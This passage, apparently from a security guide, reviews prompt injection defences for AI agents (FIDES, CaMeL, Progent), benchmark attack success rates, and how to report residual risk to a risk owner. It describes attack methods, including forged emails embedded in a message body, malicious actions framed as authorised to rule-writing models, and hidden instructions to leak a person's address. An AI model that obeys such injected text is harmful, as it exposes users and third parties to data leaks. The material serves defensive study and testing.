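CaMeL's higher score doesn't show that it is the better design. Its result comes from a newer model, o3, with different policies.

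The count of zero attacks also depends on some favourable choices. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, which Costa and colleagues discounted after inspecting them. They discounted cases such as actions that their policies allowed and attacks that changed only the text of an answer. They also labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but operators of real systems don't have a list of where attackers will write. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES's deployed form treats unlabelled data as trusted.

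### What FIDES and CaMeL guarantee

FIDES guarantees that untrusted text can't trigger a tool call that the policy forbids, and that protected data can't pass directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. These guarantees hold only if the labels and policies are correct and the user's request and the agent's configuration are trustworthy.

Costa and colleagues prove the part about confidentiality as a property called explicit secrecy:

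if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and ≈ means that an outside observer can't tell them apart. The function g is the combined effect of the tool calls the agent made. The formula means that for any series of tool calls, the observer sees the same effects whatever the secrets are.

The observer may still learn something from which tool calls the agent makes. If an agent emails a clinic only when a person's file mentions a certain illness, anyone who sees that the email went out learns about the illness, even if the message is blank. To prevent such indirect leaks, designers would have to forbid an agent that has read a secret from doing almost anything outsiders can see, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Their guarantee also excludes side channels, such as how long an action takes. CaMeL has similar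 weaknesses, and its developers demonstrated two working leaks of this kind against their own system, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

Neither system guarantees that the agent's answers are true or that its decisions are sensible. An attacker could still make the quarantined model return a misleading summary of an email. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES's planner classified a large payment as suspicious without reading the hidden description, and changed the password. This violated no policy because the planner had read only trusted data.

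### An adaptive test of Progent

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences that had done well against fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers have also tested systems such as CaMeL and FIDES mostly with attacks written before the defence existed, so they designed an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks the name and details of each tool call against a set of rules. Ordinary code applies the rules, but a language model writes them for each task and can relax them as the agent works.

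The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the rules. It described the malicious action as harmless, necessary and already authorised, so that the model would permit it. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded against it 2.6% of the time.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The adaptive attack probably did worse because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one handwritten attack template on one small model, and in one of the three environments no attack succeeded even without Progent. They did not use automated search or try to reach the attacker's goal through permitted actions alone. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this type, and their results have not been peer reviewed.

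In this test, Progent's protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

### False data without an instruction

Many defences try to stop a model from obeying instructions in untrusted text. Choi and colleagues showed that an attack can work without any instructions. An agent normally receives an email as structured text with separate fields for the sender, subject and body. The attacker writes text in the body that looks like a second email from a trusted person. An ordinary program would treat all of it as part of the body, but a language model may take it for a separate message. The agent then continues with the user's task, using the attacker's false data. Choi and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT and Claude with email access, and both named the forged sender when asked who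 had sent the message.

Choi and colleagues added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and tested them on agents built on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Against an agent with no added defence, false data succeeded 49.1% of the time and injected instructions only 0.2%. The low rate for injected instructions suggests that training has made newer models much more resistant to the benchmark's standard attacks.

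| Defence | What it does | Success rate of false data |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for attacks in the input | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans before reading untrusted data | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Adds a random code that an attacker can't guess | 28.7% |
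| CaMeL without policies | Separates the planner from the reader | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | Also tracks where data comes from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | Also tracks indirect influence on decisions | 0% |

Separating the planner from the reader did not solve the problem, because the reader returned false values and the planner used them. CaMeL's normal policies should have caught more of these cases, but a programming error removed the labels when the reader extracted a value. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's developers. Because of errors like this, operators who rely on a formal guarantee also need to test the software that implements it.

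Strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Some measures that let the agent complete more tasks were a better compromise where the operator could tolerate some successful attacks. The agent completed 81.4% of its tasks with Progent and 83.3% with randomised field names. Randomised names stop an attacker from imitating a field such as "sender", but the agent can still count a fake payment when it adds up a whole list.

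### Systems with several agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested attacks on six agents that worked together to analyse financial documents. They tried 14 types of attack with 50 texts each, and 31.2% of the attempts succeeded when written instructions were the agents' only protection.

Paul and Nandy then added four controls: signatures on messages between agents, filters on each agent's inputs and outputs, limits on which tools each role can use, and a monitor for unusual message patterns. They report that the controls reduced the attack success rate to 4.2%, although the results in their table average about 3.2%.

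Restricting agents' tools did little to stop them from accepting malicious text. Alone, it reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results from 43% to 34%, and left attacks through messages between agents succeeding 31% of the time. But it stopped every attempt in the tests to use a tool outside an agent's role. For example, an agent that could search documents but not run code still couldn't run code after an attacker took control of it.

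Signatures reduced attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%. The size of this reduction is surprising, because a signature shows which agent sent a message but not whether an attacker had manipulated that agent first. Other researchers should repeat the test before operators rely on the result. Paul and Nandy also used models from 2024 and did not adapt their attacks to the four controls.

### The email assistant, redesigned

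In the invented example, the public body doesn't need a system as complex as CaMeL. Its assistant has a narrow job, and the people who write to it aren't trusted users, so three simpler changes would do more to protect the files:

1. **The assistant can read only the sender's own file.** Ordinary code takes the sender's address from the mail system and finds the matching file. The model doesn't decide who sent the email, so false data in the body can't change which file it receives.
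2. **It opens no links.** The public body removes the web tool, which closes one way in and one way out.
3. **A caseworker sends each reply.** The assistant can only write a draft.

If the man with the parking permit sends his email again, the assistant's search for his former wife will return only his own file, and the attempt will appear in the log. Her address can appear in the draft only if it is in his file, for example in an old letter from when they lived together. The public body should therefore restrict the assistant to the parts of the file that the sender is entitled to see.

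The assistant still reads untrusted text and private data, but it can no longer send anything by itself, so it satisfies the Rule of Two. But the public body gives up some of the service. The assistant can't help a woman who writes on behalf of her elderly father, because his file doesn't match her address. Replies have to wait for office hours. If the body receives 300 emails a day and each draft takes two minutes to check, checking takes ten hours of staff time a day.

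Forged sender addresses remain a weakness. If the man makes his email appear to come from his former wife, the code will open her file. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate senders' addresses, but that wouldn't help if he knew the password to her account. The public body could send replies only to the address on file, so he would receive nothing if he forged her address but couldn't read her mail. He might then try to persuade a caseworker to change the address on file.

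Careless approval is the other main weakness. Nearly all the drafts will be harmless, so caseworkers may get used to approving them without reading closely. Ordinary code can help by displaying the sender's address and the name on the file, highlighting any home address or phone number in the draft, and removing invisible characters. The screen should not rely on the assistant's explanation of why the reply is safe, since the man's email may have influenced that too. Even then, a caseworker who must check hundreds of drafts a day will probably send some unread.

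## How is the remaining vulnerability measured?

The redesigned email assistant can do less harm, but its model may still follow a stranger's instructions. Testers estimate how often this happens by attacking the system and calculating an attack success rate. It is hard to decide which attacks to try and what to count, and two careful tests of the same model can give very different rates.

### Red teams and automated suites

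NCSC defines red teaming as playing an adversary who tries to compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and then reporting the system's weaknesses. A red team for the invented email assistant would email it as a stranger, study the replies and reword the next message. People can find attack routes that nobody has thought of, but they are slow and expensive, and two teams will not try the same things. NCSC accepts that many organisations can't afford a full exercise, and suggests that their designers at least think like an attacker regularly and before each important decision.

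An automated suite runs a stored set of attacks and counts how many succeed, so developers can repeat the same test after every change. NCSC's examples include CleverHans, a code library that measures how vulnerable a model is to inputs crafted to fool it, and Counterfit, which combines several attack programs in one tool.

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful for measuring vulnerability as models improve. According to TechFeed, Anthropic stopped using the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. It now uses one it developed with the security company Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and control of a computer screen.

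Large developers combine several methods. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic separately lists external red teaming, a live bug bounty that pays outsiders for successful attacks, and tests against adaptive attackers.

### What a rate depends on

Testers first have to define the attacker's goal. For the email assistant, success could mean that the model searches for the former wife, that it writes her address into a reply, or that the address reaches the man. Each stricter definition gives a lower success rate. Wang and colleagues classified the goals in 37 papers on attacks. The attacker wanted to make the system do the wrong thing in 30 of them, and to obtain confidential data in only four. A public body worried about leaking addresses should therefore check whether a published rate measures disclosure.

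The measured rate also depends on what the attacker knows. Nine of those 37 papers gave the attacker access to the model's internals, such as its parameters, and the other 28 limited the attacker to what an outsider could observe. A stranger who emails the public body sees only its replies, so a rate that depends on knowing the parameters may overstate that person's chances of success. That rate may still be realistic if the supplier built the assistant on a model that anyone can download.

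Anthropic could truthfully have quoted four different attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ranging from 0% to 78.6% depending on the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model controlled a graphical interface, by clicking and typing as a person would, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

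For a classifier, testers also have to decide which inputs to count. The leading image model on RobustBench got about 26% of images wrong under attack, including about 6% that it would have got wrong anyway. If testers count only the images it classified correctly before the attack, the attack's success rate is 21%.

### The email assistant's results

Suppose testers send the invented assistant 600 emails, each with a hidden instruction to find another person's file and put the address in the reply. They count a success whenever the model asks the search tool for that person, which it does 30 times:

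attack success rate = 30 ÷ 600 = 5%

Another 600 emails would probably give a slightly different figure. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 7%. This uses Wilson's method, which works better for low rates than simply adding and subtracting a margin. The interval covers only chance variation, so it doesn't account for an attacker who writes better emails than the testers did.

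At a 5% success rate per try, 20 independent tries give the 64% chance of at least one success mentioned earlier (1 − 0.95²⁰). Because the 5% is uncertain, the 64% is too. The chance would be 51% at 3.5% per try and 77% at 7%.

Now suppose the supplier offers a newer model, and it resists all 300 emails in a shorter test. Its true rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about one time in 20:

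(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

As a rule of thumb, when testers see no successes in n independent attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3 ÷ n. Even at a rate of 1%, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Physical tests are expensive to repeat, so their upper limits tend to be high. If the operator of the aerial classifier flew 20 test flights over painted tarpaulins and the classifier found the vehicle every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

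The testers then send the same 600 emails to the redesigned assistant. The model still tries to open the wrong person's file about 5% of the time, because the model is unchanged. But the search tool now opens only the sender's own file, so each successful attack can reach one file instead of 12,000. The public body would learn little about whether that limit holds by sending more of these emails. Its testers should examine the search tool as ordinary software, for example by forging a sender's address or registering two people under the same address.

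### Why repeated tries are not independent

The 64% figure assumes that each try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Suppose instead that the testers sent 20 different texts 30 times each, and that one text worked every time while the other 19 never worked. The success rate would still be 30 in 600, or 5%.

An attacker who picks one of these 20 texts at random and keeps resending it has a 5% chance of success, however many emails he sends. If he sends each text once, he is certain to succeed within 20 tries. The confidence interval is also far too narrow, because the testers tried only 20 different texts. One success in 20 gives an interval from about 1% to 24%. Testers should report how many different attacks they used as well as how many times they ran them.

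Published results show the same effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark. The last column shows the rates we would expect from the first row if attempts were independent.

| Tries | Measured success rate | Rate if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
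| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so further tries added little once attacks on the easy ones had succeeded. But assuming that tries are independent can also underestimate an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure and may do much better on the 20th try than on the first. It is therefore better to measure the success rate at several numbers of tries than to calculate it from the rate at one.

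### What developers publish

VentureBeat compared the documents that four developers had published by the spring of 2026. Anthropic reported prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing) and showed in several of them how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks on the connectors that link it to other services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta had no equivalent document for a closed model, but used AgentDojo to test its openly available ones.

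Anthropic's later figures show a large improvement on the 28-scenario benchmark. Single attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time, and attackers given 15 tries succeeded 5.5% of the time, according to TechFeed. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

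An operator who switches to a smaller model to save money should repeat the tests, because the cheaper model may be less resistant to attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick and repetitive work, largely matched the company's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it controlled a graphical interface. Most of these tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, so they measure the model more than the product.

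OpenAI reports the share of attacks that a model resists. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 99.99% against direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model, and 97.13% against indirect injection on 7 October 2026. About one indirect attack in 35 therefore succeeded. Both scores matter for an email assistant that strangers write to, because the sender addresses the model directly and may also link to a web page containing more instructions.

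### Anthropic's browser figures

Anthropic released a browser extension for Claude as a research preview in August 2025. Later that year, Anthropic tested the extension's original safeguards and an improved set on four models. The attacker in these tests combined many techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
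|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. Each figure comes from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the gap between 8.0% and 7.6% for Opus 4.5 could easily be due to chance, but the fall to 1.4% is too large to be chance.

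In May 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. Anthropic was then using a test with 129 environments. If the 31% is the share of environments in which at least one attack worked, it can't be compared with the 8.0% for Opus 4.5, which is the share of individual attacks that worked. The higher figure may therefore not mean that the newer model was weaker.

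The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that two months later the figure for Opus 5 was 0% across 129 scenarios. Anthropic also counts browser use among the areas where Opus 5 improved most on Opus 4.8. The 0% result is strong evidence of progress against the attacks in that test. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the 3 ÷ n rule would still allow attacks to succeed in up to about 2.3% of those situations. The developer chose the scenarios, so the uncertainty is larger.

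### Outside tests

Developers have an interest in low rates, so outside tests are valuable. Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It contains 17 benchmarks, including one for indirect prompt injection, and the company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The tracker's injection figure is the probability that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

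PromptArmor, another security company, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks based on methods that criminals and researchers have used against real systems. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives a 95% interval for each rate. The table shows the two tests side by side. Gray Swan's figures are as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and, for Kimi, in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

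| Model | Developer | Gray Swan, within 15 attacks | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% (from Anthropic's system card) | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% | 50.0% ± 7.1 |

Both tests show a large gap between the strongest and weakest models, but they are less useful for ranking the strongest. PromptArmor's intervals for the two Gemini models overlap, so the order of those models could be due to chance. Its interval for Opus 5 (5.8% to 14.2%) lies above the one for Gemini 4 Carbon (0.2% to 4.6%), which suggests a real difference on those tasks. PromptArmor also measured 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

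Outside testers have interests of their own. A security company gains customers when models look vulnerable, and PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates against frontier models. It also claims that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan (2026) reports a 2.5% success rate against that model. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also does private evaluations for AI developers, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with the chip maker Nvidia. The injection results show no obvious favour to Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

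### Public competitions

Competitions let thousands of people attack the same models for prize money. Andy Zou and colleagues described a particularly large one from 2025, in which the public attacked AI agents. Its results contributed to the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Anthropic later retired. Gray Swan has run 19 such contests since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Participants don't know which model they are attacking.

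The latest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, drew 4,508 people. They made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, and highest against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%.

Only about a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. The 2.8% is therefore an average over many people who never succeeded and a smaller number who found something that worked and used it repeatedly. That makes it a poor guide to the risk from a skilled attacker. It also isn't a rate for prompt injection alone, because Gray Swan uses its contests to collect jailbreaks too.

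These contests also supply new attacks for the benchmarks. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said that attackers had begun to use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. A benchmark built a year earlier might not include any attacks of this kind.

### Figures that cannot be compared

Several of the published numbers look as if they belong on the same scale but don't:

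- **Opus 4.5's 1.4% and 63%.** In both tests the attacker had up to 100 attempts. The 1.4% is the share of single attacks that worked in a browser with improved safeguards. The 63% is the chance of at least one success within 100 attempts, on a different benchmark.
- **Opus 4.5's 63% and Opus 5's 2.0%.** The newer model is probably much more resistant, but these two figures exaggerate the improvement. One allows 100 tries and the other 15, and the attacks come from different collections. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is a fair comparison because the benchmark and the number of tries were the same.
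- **GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% and Opus 5's 2.0%.** Subtracting OpenAI's score from 100% gives a success rate of 2.87%. If that is a rate per attempt, 15 independent tries would succeed about 35% of the time, whereas Anthropic's 2.0% already allows for 15 tries. Yet the attacks were different too, so this doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is the weaker model.

None of these figures can replace a test of the operator's own system. The invented public body has its own instructions, tools and correspondents, and a model that resists 98% of attacks in a coding task may resist a higher or lower share when it handles letters about parking permits.

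### CVSS and OWASP's proposal

Security teams usually rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs an account or has to trick a user, and how badly a successful attack would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into the score.

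The public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities works well for a flaw in a particular product. Its entry for EchoLeak, the exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft could fix the flaw, and customers could check that they had the fix.

A model's general tendency to obey hidden instructions is a worse fit for CVSS, which has no place for a success rate. Its metrics cover whether an attack is complex or depends on special conditions, but their values can't distinguish a model that obeys one time in 20 from one that obeys one time in 500. There is also no patched version in which the weakness is gone.

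The damage also depends on what the operator has connected to the model. A supplier who scores the model alone has to guess whether it will summarise public leaflets or search 12,000 case files. CVSS partly addresses this by letting operators adjust a score for their own environment. The public body could lower the confidentiality impact after the redesign, but it would still have nowhere to record the 5%.

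OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that supplements the CVSS score with an assessment of features that make an agent more dangerous, such as its freedom to act without approval, access to tools, memory and unpredictability. Two systems with the same flaw can therefore receive different scores, which makes it easier to decide which to fix first.

The added ratings depend on an assessor's judgement, as MATRA's do, and a single score can't show which part of the problem has changed. For example, the email assistant's score should fall after the redesign, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

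## What should the risk owner be told?

An attack success rate helps a risk owner only if she also knows what the attack was, what it could lead to and what the operator can do about it. In the invented example, the director in charge of casework needs all of this to decide whether to run the assistant. ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to report some of this information, but lets them decide much of the detail.

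### What ETSI's standard requires

ETSI's main provision on this is 5.1.3-2, under Principle 3. If developers identify an AI security threat that they cannot resolve, "this shall be communicated to System Operators so they can threat model their systems". Operators must then tell end users. ETSI adds that the message should describe in detail the risks, their potential impacts, and recommended actions to address or monitor the threats.

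In ETSI standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Several later provisions also cover what developers and operators pass on.

| Provision | Who tells whom | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers tell operators, who tell end users | Threats that developers can't resolve | Required |
| 5.1.3-2 | The same | Detailed risks, impacts and recommended actions | Recommended |
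| 5.1.4-5 | Developers and operators tell end users | Prohibited uses | Recommended |
| 5.2.3-2.2 | Operators tell end users | Why they chose a poorly documented or poorly secured component | Required |
| 5.2.3-4 | Operators tell end users | Planned model updates, in advance | Required |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Developers tell operators | Limitations, guardrails, failure modes and how often to review | Recommended |
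| 5.2.5-3 | Developers tell operators | Findings from tests | Recommended |
| 5.3.1-2.1 | Operators tell end users | Appropriate use, limitations and failure modes | Required |
| 5.3.1-2.2 | Operators tell end users | Security-relevant updates, clearly explained | Required |

Developers must therefore report that an unresolved threat exists, but ETSI only recommends that they describe it in detail or share their test findings. A one-line notice could meet the requirement. Operators have a stronger claim to details under provision 5.3.1-2, which requires an outside developer to give them "all necessary information" to help them guide end users. An operator could reasonably argue that this information includes how often an attack worked.

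The duty also begins only once a developer has identified a threat and can't resolve it. A developer who has cut an attack's success rate from 5% to 0.5% might regard the threat as resolved. Operators could avoid disputes over what counts as resolved by signing contracts that require suppliers to report every known weakness that attackers can still exploit.

Provision 5.1.3-2 doesn't mention the risk owner, so an operator could tell its end users about a threat without its security team telling the director. It also doesn't cover affected entities, such as the former wife in the example. ETSI recommends supporting them during and after an incident, but no provision requires anyone to warn them about an unresolved threat beforehand.

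In a non-binding NCSC blog post, David C advises that security teams and "those owning the risk" need to know that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, which no product can fully mitigate. He also warns buyers against suppliers who claim to "stop" prompt injection, and prefers those who understand how their product reduces it.

### What "may be vulnerable" leaves out

DSIT commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write a guide to its Code. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples of how developers could report unresolved threats. For a chatbot that summarises documents, he suggests telling operators that it may be vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, so that they can add safeguards such as checks on PDF files. For a fraud detection model, he suggests telling operators to monitor inputs for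 suspicious patterns, because some risk of evasion remains.

These are brief illustrations, and the guide separately recommends documenting the likelihood and severity of each threat. But if the supplier of the email assistant copied the chatbot example and wrote only, "The assistant may be vulnerable to prompt injection," the statement would be true of both the original assistant, which could search 12,000 files and reply without review, and the redesigned one. The director couldn't tell from it which one she was running.

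### Building the record

A fuller record begins with the **weakness**, described in words the director would use, and the version of the system that has it. It then covers **who can exploit the weakness and how easily**, which depends on the access and skill an attacker needs and whether they can try again after failing.

The risk owner should be told both the test evidence and its limits. They need to know how many attempts the testers made, what goal counted as success, and which kinds of attack the testers left out.

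The **worst credible consequence** is the most serious harm that an attacker could cause along a path that exists in this system. It is best described as something that happens to a person, since "loss of confidentiality" could mean a leaked leaflet or the leaked address of someone in hiding. "Credible" rules out harms that the controls prevent. The redesigned assistant can't send a stranger all 12,000 files, so a record that warned of this would give the director reason to doubt the rest. The consequence also has to be specific to how the system is used. Sotiropoulos rates indirect prompt injection High for a chatbot used in recruitment and Low for one that summarises internal documents.

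The record should list the **controls in place**, separating those in ordinary code from those that depend on a model or on a person's attention. It should describe **what the operator must do** as tasks that somebody can later check. The **unknowns** need a separate field because readers may otherwise mistake a missing test result for a good one. The record also needs an **owner and a review date**.

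Here is an invented entry for the redesigned assistant.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | The model sometimes follows instructions that an outsider has written in an email or in a letter on file. No complete fix exists. This applies to release 2 of the assistant and the model version supplied with it. |
| Who can exploit it | Anyone who can send an email. It takes no account or technical skill, and the sender can try again at no cost. |
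| Test evidence and limits | In 600 test emails, the model tried to open another person's file 30 times (5%; 95% interval 3.5% to 7%). The search tool returned only the sender's file each time. Testers wrote the emails in advance and did not adapt them to the replies. |
| Worst credible consequence | A violent former partner learns where someone now lives. This could happen if the address is in a part of his own file that the assistant can read, or if he takes over her email account, and a caseworker then sends the draft. |
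| Controls in ordinary code | The search tool opens only the permitted parts of the sender's own file. The assistant can't open links. Replies go only to the email address on file. |
| Controls that depend on people | A caseworker reads and sends every draft. |
| What the operator must do | Keep sender authentication switched on. Confirm identity by telephone before changing an email address on file. Check the log for refused searches every week. |
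| What is unknown | How often an attacker who adapts would succeed. How many files contain another person's current address. How often caseworkers miss a planted detail. |
| Owner and review | The director in charge of casework. Review in six months, and before any new model version, tool or source of text. |

Knowing what is still unknown helps the director decide what to do next. Within days, staff could search a sample of files for other people's addresses. Measuring caseworkers' attention is harder, but a manager could plant a few harmless errors in drafts and count how many the caseworkers catch. If the director were told only the 5% figure, she might instead pay for a more resistant model, which would do little about either gap.

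Caseworkers are end users, so the public body must tell them about the threat too, but they don't need the whole entry. They need to know that a draft may contain what the sender told the assistant to write, and that they should check every address in it. A public notice should leave out details that would help an attacker.

The same fields work for the aerial classifier. A painted tarpaulin may hide a vehicle from it, and anyone who can reach the ground below the aircraft can exploit that weakness. The entry should report the 20 successful test flights together with the upper limit of about 14% on the failure rate, and list the patterns, heights and weather that the testers tried. The main instruction to the operator might be not to treat an empty picture as proof that an area is clear.

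### Words and numbers for likelihood

The director may also ask how likely a leak is. The 5% measures only how often the model obeys in a test, and the likelihood of a leak also depends on how many people will try, how skilled they are and how well the other controls work. Assessors therefore have to make a judgement, which they often express in words such as "unlikely".

Readers tend to misinterpret words such as "very likely". In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probability each one was meant to convey. The panel defines "very likely" as more than 90% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%. The volunteers' estimates were closer to 50%, so they took strong statements to be weaker than the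 panel intended. Their estimates also varied widely, partly with their political views and beliefs about climate change.

Volunteers who saw the numerical range next to the word in the sentence gave estimates that were more consistent and closer to the panel's definitions, whatever their views. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages.

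British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale called the probability yardstick, which assigns an approximate range to each term.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to 100% |

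The yardstick makes writers use terms consistently, but it doesn't help a reader who never looks at it. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle, Hannah Fraser and colleagues tested the equivalent American scale on 924 people. When the probability range appeared in brackets after the term, readers' interpretations agreed with the scale 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% when they had no guide. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when readers pointed at the term, did not substantially help. A security team that adopts the yardstick should print the range every time it uses a term, rather than rely on a table in an appendix.

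The yardstick can also mislead readers if the writer leaves out the number of attempts. The 5% chance per email is a "remote chance", but the 64% chance over 20 independent emails is "likely". The scale is also coarse at the low end, where security teams most need precision, because every rate up to 5% is a "remote chance".

An assessor might write that a stranger is highly unlikely (10% to 20%) to obtain another person's address through the redesigned assistant in the next 12 months. The period matters as much as the percentage. The assessor should add that confidence in this estimate is low, because nobody has measured how often caseworkers miss a planted detail. British analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement separately from its probability.

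### Which document can carry the record?

Developers and operators already produce several kinds of document that could include some of this information.

| Document | What it can express | What it leaves out or handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model's intended uses, test results and limitations | The operator's data, tools and safeguards |
| System card | Attack success rates with and without the developer's safeguards | The operator's configuration, and who could suffer harm |
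| AI bill of materials | Which models, data, software and controls are in a system | How those parts combine to cause harm |
| VEX statement | Whether one known vulnerability affects a product | How often an attack works, or how far a control reduces the harm |
| Security case | Why the evidence supports a claim about a particular use | A quick answer for someone searching many products |

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the **model card**, a short document that accompanies a trained model. It describes the model's intended use, test data and caveats, and gives separate results for different groups and conditions. For the aerial classifier, a card could list error rates for snow, forest and desert. A developer could also include results under attack, but can't describe the consequences of an error without knowing whether the labels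 go to an analyst or steer the aircraft.

A **system card** usually covers more, including the developer's safeguards and the results of adversarial tests. The supplier of the email assistant could use one to choose between two models. But the developer of a general-purpose model writes one card for thousands of customers and can't know that this customer has connected the model to case files.

### Bills of materials and the G7 elements

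A **software bill of materials** is an inventory of the components in a product. If researchers discover that someone has poisoned a public dataset, an operator with complete inventories can search them to find every system that used the dataset.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials (SBOM), which seven national agencies produced with the European Commission. These elements add to the minimum elements for ordinary software, which the US cyber security agency CISA and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 elements are voluntary. In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cyber security agency ANSSI says it expects them to change as AI develops.

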